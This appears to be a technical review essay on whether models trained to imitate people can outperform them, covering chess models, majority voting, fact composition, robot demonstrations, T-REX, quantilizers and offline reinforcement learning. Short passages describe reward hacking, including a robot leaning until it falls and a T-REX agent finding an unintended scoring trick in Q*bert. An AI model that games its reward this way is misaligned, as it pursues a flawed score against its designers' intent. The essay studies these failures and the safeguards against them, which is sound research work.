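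Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players isn't explained by random mistakes. Removing such mistakes therefore improves the weaker group's play much more. To check this, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. Moves varied most among players rated under 1000 and least among players rated under 1500, which fits their explanation.

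This is suggestive evidence, but it comes from only three models. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the measure covers openings and some endgames but little of the middlegame, where many blunders happen. It also counts choices between equally good moves as diversity, although a vote between those moves gains nothing. In theory, the gain depends on whether the best move is also the most common one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single demonstrator is enough if this person usually finds the best move and otherwise moves at random.

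Frisoni and colleagues provide some evidence against another possible explanation, that a network of this size can't play much better than 1500 from text alone. They trained the three ChessFormer models further on grandmasters' games, along with a fourth model of the same size whose original training games had no rating cap. The versions built on the fourth model played clearly better than the others. The choice of training games therefore seems to matter more here than the network's size.

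Chess positions rarely repeat, so the model often can't rely on a count of the moves that different players made in the same position. It has to use similar positions to estimate what the crowd would play. Zhang and colleagues looked at the model's internal activity and found that it groups positions partly by who is winning, which suggests that it applies what it learned from one game to another. A low temperature then favors the moves that the model expects to be popular, even in positions that no player in the data ever faced.

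### Independent and shared errors

Abreu and colleagues tested the vote using errors they controlled. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that a language model could not have already learned the answers. They gave each simulated expert the true answer for a fixed share of the facts and a random false answer of the right type for the rest, such as the wrong country for a person's birthplace. They then generated 10 million short paragraphs stating the experts' answers and trained GPT-2 on them.

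With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%, as the averaging proof predicts. The right answer usually wins the vote even though most experts are wrong about any given fact. About 20 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 split their votes among the wrong ones, so if there are 40 plausible wrong answers, each gets about two votes. The number of experts also matters, because with only five there is a one-in-three chance that none of them knows a given fact.

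This is the best case for voting, because the experts' errors were independent by design. Chess players' errors are only partly independent. Anderson and colleagues found that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Random guessing among the legal moves would do far worse, so people must share some of these mistakes. In one position, the Maias predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a vote among weaker players would probably choose that move.

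Language models share errors too, which limits the gain from polling several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but the others often gave the same wrong answer.

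Voting works better when it cancels one model's random errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common answer from several solutions sampled from the same model raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers about Wikipedia passages. Both results support the mechanism, but neither compares the models with the people who wrote their training data, so they don't show that it lets a model outperform those people.

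Some readers of Zhang and colleagues' paper thought "transcendence" too grand a word. One called the result a simple ensemble effect, the familiar gain from combining several judgments, and pointed out that it disappears among stronger players. Another noted that simple statistical rules often outperform experts even when built only to predict the experts' judgments. These objections concern the finding's importance more than its truth. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

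Voting also discards some of the players' skill. If only one player in ten sees a winning sacrifice, a model at zero temperature will never play it, unless the other nine disagree so widely that no other move gets more support. Frisoni and colleagues similarly say that chess models that learn from many players at once suppress rare but effective strategies. A low temperature therefore limits the model to how well the demonstrators would play if they always chose the most popular move, rather than to how well the average demonstrator plays.

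### Human moves in a game no human would play

In any single position, always choosing the most common move keeps a program close to human behavior. If there are 30 legal moves, people play the most common one at least 1/30 of the time, so the program plays it at most 30 times as often as they do. It never chooses a move that people would make once in a billion times. A low temperature makes rare behavior rarer, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare action common if it earns a high reward.

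This guarantee holds only if the program predicts exactly what people would do, and real models predict it only approximately. ChessFormer also chooses its moves one character at a time. Suppose a pawn move that begins with "e" has a probability of 40%, and three knight moves, which all begin with "N", have 15% each. "N" is then the most probable first character, at 45%, so the model makes a knight move that people choose only 15% of the time. Such models also sometimes write illegal moves, which never occur in the records of real games. When Frisoni and colleagues had their grandmaster imitators always choose the most probable character, between 13% and 22% of games against Stockfish included an illegal move.

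Even a program that perfectly predicted single human moves would play unusual games if it always played the most likely move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model unrelated to the one discussed here despite its name, reports that the best program in its tests predicts human moves correctly 57% of the time. If moves are treated as independent, a person would match that program's first choice 38 times in a row in about one game out of two billion. A program that always plays that choice does so in every game. Such games are strange because the player never has an odd idea or a lapse of attention, as people often do, and not just because the exact sequence of moves is improbable, which is true of any long game.

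Taken together, the moves may also not resemble one person's play. The most common move in one position might start an attack that a cautious majority would abandon two moves later. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the usual measure of human likeness, the share of moves predicted correctly, because it doesn't capture whether a player behaves consistently over time. When its models of 16 world champions searched a few moves ahead, they matched fewer of the champions' individual moves but came closer to their overall style.

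## One model trained on many specialists

A majority vote fails on any subject that most people get wrong in the same way. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who know the subject write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues tested this with the same kind of invented facts they had used to study voting. Their network linked about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things through 54,500 facts. An algorithm sorted the facts into 5,000 clusters of about 11 related facts each, and each cluster served as a possible area of expertise. Each simulated expert knew some clusters, held false beliefs about others, and wrote short paragraphs. The researchers then trained a language model on all the paragraphs without identifying their authors.

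### Learning from whoever writes about a subject

An exact copy of several experts gives each answer a weighted average of their probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about x came from expert i. The proof that a copy of many chess players can't beat the best of them assumed that the weights $g(i \mid x)$ were equal in every position. If the weights are higher for experts who know the subject, the copy can beat every expert, even at a temperature of 1.

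For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the copy can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the score that expert a can expect on question x, and the average runs over the test questions. In words, the expert who does better on a question must, on the whole, also be the one who writes more about it.

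Suppose an exam is half law and half cryptography. A lawyer and a cryptographer each score 90% in their own field and 30% in the other, so both average 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model trained to imitate their writing scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both halves. It beats both people on the whole exam, although the lawyer still beats it on law. If each writes half of the text about each field, the model scores 60%. If each writes only 20% of the text about their own field, it scores 42%, which is worse than either person.

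The condition doesn't guarantee success, but it is necessary. If the lawyer were also better at cryptography, no mixture of the two could beat the lawyer.

In the experiment, a setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. When an expert wrote about a person or place, each related fact went into the paragraph with probability

$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

where s is the expert's accuracy in that fact's cluster. At α = 1, experts never write about clusters in which they are always wrong. At α = 0.8, they include a fact from such a cluster 20% of the time. That is enough to swamp the correct statements when each expert knows little. The table shows the share of statements about a typical fact that would be correct if experts knew each cluster either completely or not at all.

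| α | Each expert knows 1% of facts | Each expert knows 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% |

Abreu and colleagues tested experts who knew 1% or 10% of the facts, with α between 0.8 and 1. The model was nearly perfect when enough experts kept to their specialties, but its accuracy fell as experts strayed further from them. If 100 experts each know a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts are unknown to all of them. With 500 experts, that share falls to less than 1%.

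The experiment is a limited test of shared misconceptions because the experts' false beliefs were again random, so a vote could have removed many of them. Among real people, believers in a popular myth can write far more text than the few specialists who know better.

### Breadth on a real exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. Subject experts around the world wrote the questions and chose ones that a quick internet search can't answer, according to *All evaluations*, a guide by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the exam reports that the best model scored 8% in early 2025. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that this model, released in November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools.

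Hardly anyone could master so many fields, so broad knowledge is an advantage on the exam. But breadth alone can't explain the rise, because the models that scored 8% had also trained on text about every academic subject. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering.

Tools also raise the score. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*. To find out how much of the score comes from imitating many specialists, researchers would have to give the exam to a base model without tools and compare its score in each field with the scores of people who work in that field.

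### Questions that no single expert can answer

Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model trained on the writing of both might. Abreu and colleagues tested skill generalization with questions of this kind.

Each simulated expert now covered one cluster and made no mistakes. The researchers trained a larger model, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 two-step sentences, in which both facts belonged to the same expert, as examples of the format. They then tested the model on about 65,000 questions that combined facts from different experts. The model had to answer without writing down the middle step.

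With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of these questions correctly, although it knew nearly all the single facts. A program that ignores the first half of the question and gives the most common answer to the second half would score 20%. Another shortcut, naming something that a different fact links directly to the subject of the question, would be right at most 9% of the time. Even if the two shortcuts never worked on the same question, together they would get only about 29% right, so the model probably did join some facts.

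Accuracy rose steadily with more examples of combined facts. Varying the wording helped less. Rephrasing the paragraphs of single facts raised accuracy to 37%, and rephrasing the two-step sentences had no effect. Letting the model write down the middle step helped most, raising accuracy above 60%. This splits a question that no expert could answer into two that some expert could, so the model only has to select the right knowledge twice.

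Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why more examples should help. A model could memorize each two-step answer separately, or store the single facts once and look up two in a row. If training favors the simplest solution that fits the data, looking facts up becomes the simpler solution once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed complexity that a second lookup adds. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, but the model got two-thirds of the test questions wrong.

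### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

People have made discoveries by joining facts from separate fields. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much. Twenty-five articles supported the claim that dietary fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, and another 34 discussed how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. No citations connected the two groups, and nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help these patients.

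A clinical trial later supported the idea, as Swanson reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The trial's researchers concluded that fish oil may help people with Raynaud's tolerate cold. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes the small trial, in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew who had which.

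Swanson's task was harder than the one Abreu and colleagues gave their model. A question about who governs the place where Glimmerhold died specifies both steps, and the model only has to follow them. Nobody had asked Swanson about fish oil and Raynaud's, so he had to notice that changes in the blood connected them. The links were also uncertain, so his result was a hypothesis to test.

### Joining facts without writing the steps

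A test of whether real models join facts has to rule out that they have already read the combined answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say the United States only because the actress and the country often appear together. The researchers therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in the training data.

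In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a stricter test using invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on who was married to whom in a fictional saga and where each spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included answers to two-step questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243 couples, the models had learned the separate facts and answered the two-step questions well when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

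The same models succeeded when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a well-known one. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often correctly answer who created Kevin's favorite language.

Whether a model can combine a fact with others seems to depend on whether training has already used that fact in combination. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the data also included sentences that combined two facts. GPT-2 then correctly answered up to 76% of two-step questions about those people. For everyone else, it correctly answered only about 1%, even when it knew 97% of the single facts about them.

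*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) traces the problem to the order of a network's layers. In the paper's eight-layer model, the lower layers worked out the middle step, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only passed it on. The upper layers therefore didn't learn to look up that fact unless training also used it as the second half of a combination.

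This may also explain why the simplicity argument was too optimistic. If a network needs a second copy of every fact for its upper layers, joining facts in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues would take 109,000 entries, more than the 80,000 needed to memorize the examples.

One possible remedy is a looped network, which runs the same layers twice so that both steps can use the same stored facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this helped a great deal. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard network and a plain looped one both answered at most 1.2% of questions whose middle step had never served as a link in training. Zhang and Chen used only a few two-step examples per fact, and they note that looped networks can succeed with many more. Their own modified design, when trained to predict every word as language models are, peaked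 at 78% accuracy on average, but its accuracy declined as training continued.

Large commercial models do better with facts they already know well. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four steps. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

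Gemini's scores depended partly on extra computation. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more text to process but no more information. Without these numbers, it scored 46% on two-step questions. Users also can't fully switch off the model's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned in writing without the software showing it.

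The results with invented facts and those with real ones need not conflict. A famous person's age at death appears in many documents and may be combined with many other facts, whereas an invented fact appears only where the researchers put it. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts in ordinary long documents can replace explicit practice in combining them. If this exposure explains the difference, models will be worst at combining obscure findings that nobody has combined before, which are the ones that could lead to a discovery like Swanson's.

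But a model can use a search tool to put both articles into the same prompt instead of joining the findings silently. Even the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine facts that appeared together in a prompt. The harder part is then deciding which articles to look for.

### Human facts and new combinations

When a model selects the right specialist's answer to a single question, the answer is one that a person who knows the subject would give. A long document written this way can be much less human, because few people could write a report that is expert in law, cryptography and medicine throughout. A perfect predictor of human text wouldn't normally write one either, because it would reproduce the writer's mistakes, such as a lawyer's mistakes about cryptography.

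Combining facts weakens the bound on rare behavior even for short answers. Abreu and colleagues took every fact in their training data from simulated experts, but no expert could have given the combined answers except by guessing. A model kept from stating unusual facts could still draw an unusual conclusion from ordinary facts. Two harmless findings might together reveal a cure or a way to hurt people, and a rule against conclusions that no person has drawn would block the cure as well as the harmful method.

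Such conclusions can also be hard for one person to check. Swanson's argument rested on 59 articles, few enough for one person to read. But if a model combines five claims from five fields, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. A specialist may be able to check only one of them. A team of specialists could check all five, but they would also need to check that the claims fit together, for example that two fields use the same term to mean the same thing. The conclusion might still need to be tested by experiment, as Swanson's hypothesis did.

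## Robots trained on the best of uneven human demonstrations

People who steer a robot through the same task differ more in skill than in knowledge. A policy that copies them all equally also copies the clumsy attempts, so developers try to make it learn more from the better ones. Some methods only select from the demonstrations, while others also let the robot practice. Whether the robot practices largely determines whether it can outperform the best demonstrator.

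### Better, adequate and worse operators

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people operate robot arms remotely and record 50 demonstrations each. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the less skilled operators took longer to finish. The researchers then trained policies on different groups' recordings. In a simulated task called Square, the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod.

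| Training data for Square | Success with plain cloning | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recordings, worse operators | 22% | 39% |
| 100 recordings, adequate operators | 27% | 45% |
| 100 recordings, better operators | 59% | 66% |
| 200 recordings, better and worse | 47% | 73% |
| 200 recordings, better and adequate | 57% | 74% |

The version with memory also uses what happened just before the current situation. Adding the worst operators' recordings to the best ones lowered plain cloning's success rate by 12 percentage points but raised that of the version with memory by seven. One likely reason is that a network with memory can detect from the last few movements how an attempt is going and continue in the same manner, instead of blending two people's habits. Good data still helped more than mixed data. With 200 recordings from a single experienced operator, the version with memory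 succeeded 84% of the time.

These figures compare policies with one another, not with the operators, so they don't show that any robot outperformed the people it copied. They are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each policy at many points during training and reported its best result.

### Keeping the best recordings

The simplest remedy is to score each recording, for example by whether the task succeeded and how long it took, and train a policy to imitate only the top fraction. A policy that copied these recordings exactly would match their average performance, which can be better than the best operator's usual performance but not better than the best recordings. If the best operator succeeds in 70% of attempts, a policy trained only on successful attempts could in principle succeed every time.

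Filtering assumes that the operator's actions caused the success. If the nut was in an easy position, the filter may keep a mediocre attempt that doesn't show the robot how to handle hard positions. Filtering also leaves less training data, since the top 10% of 300 recordings is only 30. Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies for their more complex tasks performed much worse when trained on half or a fifth of the data.

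### Weighting each action

A clumsy recording may still contain an excellent grasp. Advantage-weighted regression therefore judges each action separately. Developers first add up the reward that followed each recorded action. They then train a network to predict how much reward usually follows from each situation. The difference between the two is the action's estimated advantage, A, which is positive if things went better than usual. Finally, they clone all the data but give the better actions more weight:

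$$\max_\theta \sum_i e^{A(s_i,a_i)/\beta}\,\ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The setting β controls how strongly the weights favor good actions. When it is very large, all weights are close to 1 and the method becomes ordinary cloning.

Suppose operators approach the rod slowly in 25% of attempts and always succeed, and approach it fast in the other 75% and succeed a third of the time. Their overall success rate is 50%, so a slow approach has an advantage of 0.5 and a fast one −0.17. With β = 0.25, slow approaches get a weight of 7.4 and fast ones get 0.51. The new policy approaches slowly 83% of the time and succeeds in 89% of attempts.

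Such a policy can beat every complete recording by combining good parts of different recordings, but it learns only from actions that somebody took. It also depends on estimating each action's value well, which is hard to do from human data. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put a can in a bin and one that tossed it outside the bin. Two offline reinforcement learning methods succeeded only 45% and 6% of the time, although the data included rewards for success. Plain cloning, which ignored the rewards, succeeded 64% of the time. Neither reinforcement learning method was advantage-weighted regression, but both also had to estimate the value of actions from recorded data.

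### Learning a reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that can go further. It needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best, but no scores and no record of which actions the demonstrator chose. A network assigns a reward to each situation, and the rewards along a demonstration add up to a predicted total $\hat J$. Training adjusts the network so that the better demonstration in each pair gets the higher total. If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the network's probability for that order is

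$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{e^{\hat J_j}}{e^{\hat J_i} + e^{\hat J_j}}$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm. With totals of 2 and 3, for example, the probability is 73% and the loss 0.31. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration look optimal, which is a problem for older methods that infer rewards from behavior. Here it gives every pair a probability of 50%, so training moves away from it.

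The robot then uses reinforcement learning to maximize this learned reward. If the higher-ranked demonstrations cover more distance, the network may learn to reward forward movement, so the robot can earn more reward by going farther than any demonstrator did. In one simulated task, the best demonstration moved a two-legged body 12.5 units. The T-REX policy moved it 46.9 units by crawling like the demonstrators, but faster. A program trained on the true reward moved it 199 units.

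Brown and colleagues also tested eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations of each by partly trained programs. T-REX's average score was higher than the best demonstration in seven of them. In Breakout, it averaged 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. With demonstrations by novice human players, T-REX beat the best one in three games out of five. It scored about 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best novice demonstration scored 4,210, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best scored 2,600. The games it failed at involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals at once, and a ranking of a dozen attempts may contain too little information about how to do that.

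The rankings in those tests came from the true game scores. When online workers ranked videos of the programs' games instead, they put between 59% and 88% of pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games out of eight. So the method tolerates a fair number of ranking mistakes, but it cannot correct a ranking that consistently favors the wrong thing. It can also learn the wrong goal from a correct ranking, as it did in Pong, where it learned to prefer long games with no clear winner.

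A system that receives the true reward can outperform its demonstrators without a ranking of their demonstrations. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), the learner uses an expert's example to speed up its own trial and error, and relies on its own experience once that seems more useful.

### Estimating skill when nobody has scored it

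Large collections of demonstrations often lack scores or rankings. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate the demonstrators' skill from the differences between them. Suppose two people contribute equal amounts of data, and 20% of one person's actions and 80% of the other's are good. A good action comes from the more skilled person 80% of the time, and a bad one 20% of the time. A network trained to guess who produced each action therefore learns something about which actions are good.

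The method begins with random guesses about each demonstrator's skill. It trains the network on those guesses, uses the trained network to count each person's good actions, and repeats. The data alone can't show which of the two groups of actions is the good one, so a person has to check at least one example. The network's scores then serve as the reward while the learner practices in a simulator.

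In the hardest test, six simulated demonstrators took only 5% to 15% of their actions from a well-trained policy and the rest from an early, much weaker version of it. With a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored 5,932, while plain cloning scored 1,473 and the best demonstrator would average about 2,090. The method far outperformed every demonstrator but fell short of the well-trained policy, which scored 6,766. It also beat the best demonstrator in three other tasks, though by less in some.

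The estimates of skill were too high in this test. For the four-legged robot they ranged from 15% to 25%, although they ranked the six demonstrators correctly. When the true values ranged from 10% to 90%, the estimates were almost exact. Similar demonstrators are harder to tell apart, and if they were identical, the method would have no differences to use.

The method also keeps a set of the actions it rates highest, and its score depends heavily on the size of that set. Pan and colleagues kept 10%, the true share of good actions, which developers wouldn't know for real data. Keeping 5% worked about as well, but the score fell to 3,663 at 15% and to 1,757 at 20%. Real demonstrations may also be harder to sort because people go wrong in many different ways, whereas all six simulated demonstrators drew their bad actions from the same weak policy.

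### When nobody can demonstrate the task

Selection doesn't help if nearly every attempt fails. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks that skilled operators could hardly do by remote control: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker from one robot hand to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. Their system, GLIDE, uses a coding agent to write a program that corrects the operator's commands before they reach the robot. When the operator lifts the plate, for instance, the program limits the difference in height between the two grippers so the plate stays level. After every ten attempts, the agent studies the recordings and revises the program.

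The same program can also correct the trained policy's commands. The table gives successes in ten trials.

| | Plate | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operators with the program | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Policy from successes only, with the program | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Policy from all attempts, with the program | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy from successes only, without the program | 0 | 2 | 5 |
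| Policy from all attempts, without the program | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With the program's help, the robot did much better than operators working alone, but no better than operators who had the same help, so the extra ability came largely from the program. Operators did less well with rules that a human expert wrote for the same purpose, succeeding two, six and six times.

When the program was active, policies trained on both failures and successes did better in all three tasks than policies trained on successes alone. A failed attempt may include a good grasp and a steady lift before the tomatoes fall, and filtering out failures would discard them. The results are only weak evidence against simple filtering, because the differences were one or two trials in ten and the mixed data sets were larger, with 60 attempts at pouring wine instead of 30. Without the program, policies trained on successes alone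 did slightly better at pouring.

### How much filtering can change behavior

Filtering limits how often the robot does anything unusual. Let D(b) be the share of recordings that contain some behavior b, such as dropping the nut. If developers keep a fraction q of all recordings, the share of the kept ones that contain b is

$$Q_q(b) = \frac{\text{share of all recordings that contain } b \text{ and are kept}}{q} \;\le\; \frac{D(b)}{q}$$

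because the recordings that contain b and survive the filter can't outnumber all those that contain b. An exact copy of the kept recordings therefore shows any behavior at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did.

If developers keep a tenth of the recordings (q = 0.1), filtering can make a behavior at most ten times as common. A behavior that occurs in one recording out of 1,000 can then occur in at most one out of 100, and a one-in-a-billion behavior can become at most a one-in-100-million behavior. This limit holds however developers choose which recordings to keep. For example, training only on the better third of the operators in the robomimic study makes any behavior at most three times as common.

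This limits every density ratio. Keeping 10% of the recordings gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and nothing becomes more than ten times as likely. In the earlier example, an answer became ten million times as likely even though the KL divergence was only about one-fifteenth as large.

Advantage weighting has a similar but looser limit. Advantages average zero in each situation, so the weights average at least 1, and no action becomes more frequent by a factor larger than its weight. In the example with the rod, this factor is at most 7.4 for each decision, but the factors multiply over a long task.

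T-REX has no such limit. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, it learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy over the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. This was harmless in a game, but a robot trained the same way could learn a harmful shortcut that no operator had taken.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed using the 1/q limit as a safety guarantee. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how often a person would take each one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. If the score counts only cancer cases, a system that maximizes it might cause other deadly diseases, so that fewer people live to develop cancer. People would almost never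 do this, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do it at most ten times as often as they would, which is still very rarely.

Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer's actions is at most 1/q times the expected harm from ordinary human actions, even if the score doesn't measure harm. A smaller q brings higher scores but a weaker guarantee. Developers face the same tradeoff when they pick among a language model's own samples.

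The guarantee is weaker when the people being imitated cause harm more often. If they cause some harm in 5% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause it in half of cases. This happens when the harmful actions all score in the top 10%. If nearly all of the top 10% are harmful, choosing at random among them gives little protection.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a program trained by reinforcement learning to maximize them leaned until it fell over. Policies cloned from the top-scoring human demonstrations did better than those trained by reinforcement learning in all three tasks. They clearly beat those cloned from all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. In the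 other two tasks, they did somewhat worse.

Carey points out that the proof doesn't strictly apply to a trained policy, because the policy only approximates the filtered behavior and learns from a sample of what people would do. Carey also shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if the score may leave out serious harms but not unlimited benefits. Otherwise the filter might remove a rare action that does enormous good.

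Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Suppose a harmful plan takes nine steps, and people take each step 10% of the time when they have the chance. They complete the plan about once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 completes it every time if each step has the highest score. If the quantilizer chooses among whole plans instead, it is at most ten times as likely as people to complete the harmful one, but it performs only as well as the top tenth of complete human plans.

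## Maze datasets and the joining of partial routes

Advantage-weighted regression undervalues a good action if the demonstrator made a mistake soon afterwards. Offline reinforcement learning can correct this by combining information from different recordings. The learner gets a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and rewards, and can't try anything out during training. Researchers often test these methods on simulated mazes, where they can check whether any recording contains a given route.

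### A route that nobody took

Suppose one demonstrator repeatedly walks from A through a junction B to a dead end, and another walks equally often from D through B to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. Nobody walks from A to the goal, but the recordings contain every step of that route. Researchers call joining such pieces trajectory stitching.

A cloned policy that starts at A walks to B, as the first demonstrator always did. In half of the recordings, the demonstrator turns from B towards the dead end, so a policy that sees only its current position takes the wrong turn half the time. A policy that remembers where it came from does worse, because everyone who came from A went to the dead end. Keeping only the successful recordings doesn't solve the problem either, since they all start at D and don't show what to do at A.

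Offline reinforcement learning usually estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. The Bellman update calculates this value from the reward r for the step and the value of the best action in the next situation, s′:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so rewards count for less the later they come. The table shows two rounds of updates with γ = 0.9.

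| Step | Initial value | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B to dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D to B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the first round, only the step that reaches the goal gains value. In the second, the best action at B is worth 1, so any step into B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This includes the step from A, although every recorded trip from A earned no reward. A learner that always takes the highest-valued action now walks from A to B and on to the goal.

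Each further round passes value back one more step. If ten recorded routes all cross at B, the learner can join any of the ten ways in to any of the ten ways out. This gives it 100 routes to choose from, of which the demonstrators took only ten.

### Overestimated values

The table lists only actions that someone took. A neural network assigns a value to every possible action, and some of its estimates for untried actions are too high. The Bellman update makes this worse by picking the highest value. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth zero, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 1.5, and the update will pass this error back to earlier situations. A learner that could practice would try the action, receive no reward and lower its estimate, but an offline learner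 never gets this correction.

Reinforcement learning can do much worse when it has to learn from recordings alone. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of test tasks for this setting, called offline reinforcement learning. One task was to control a simulated one-legged robot using recordings of a partly trained policy. On a scale where random actions score 0, a standard method called soft actor-critic scored 100 when it could practice, but only 0.8 when it learned from the recordings. Plain cloning of the recorded actions scored 29.

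*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method that deliberately keeps the estimates low, and it scored 58 on the same task. It minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{Bellman target}\big)^2\Big]$$

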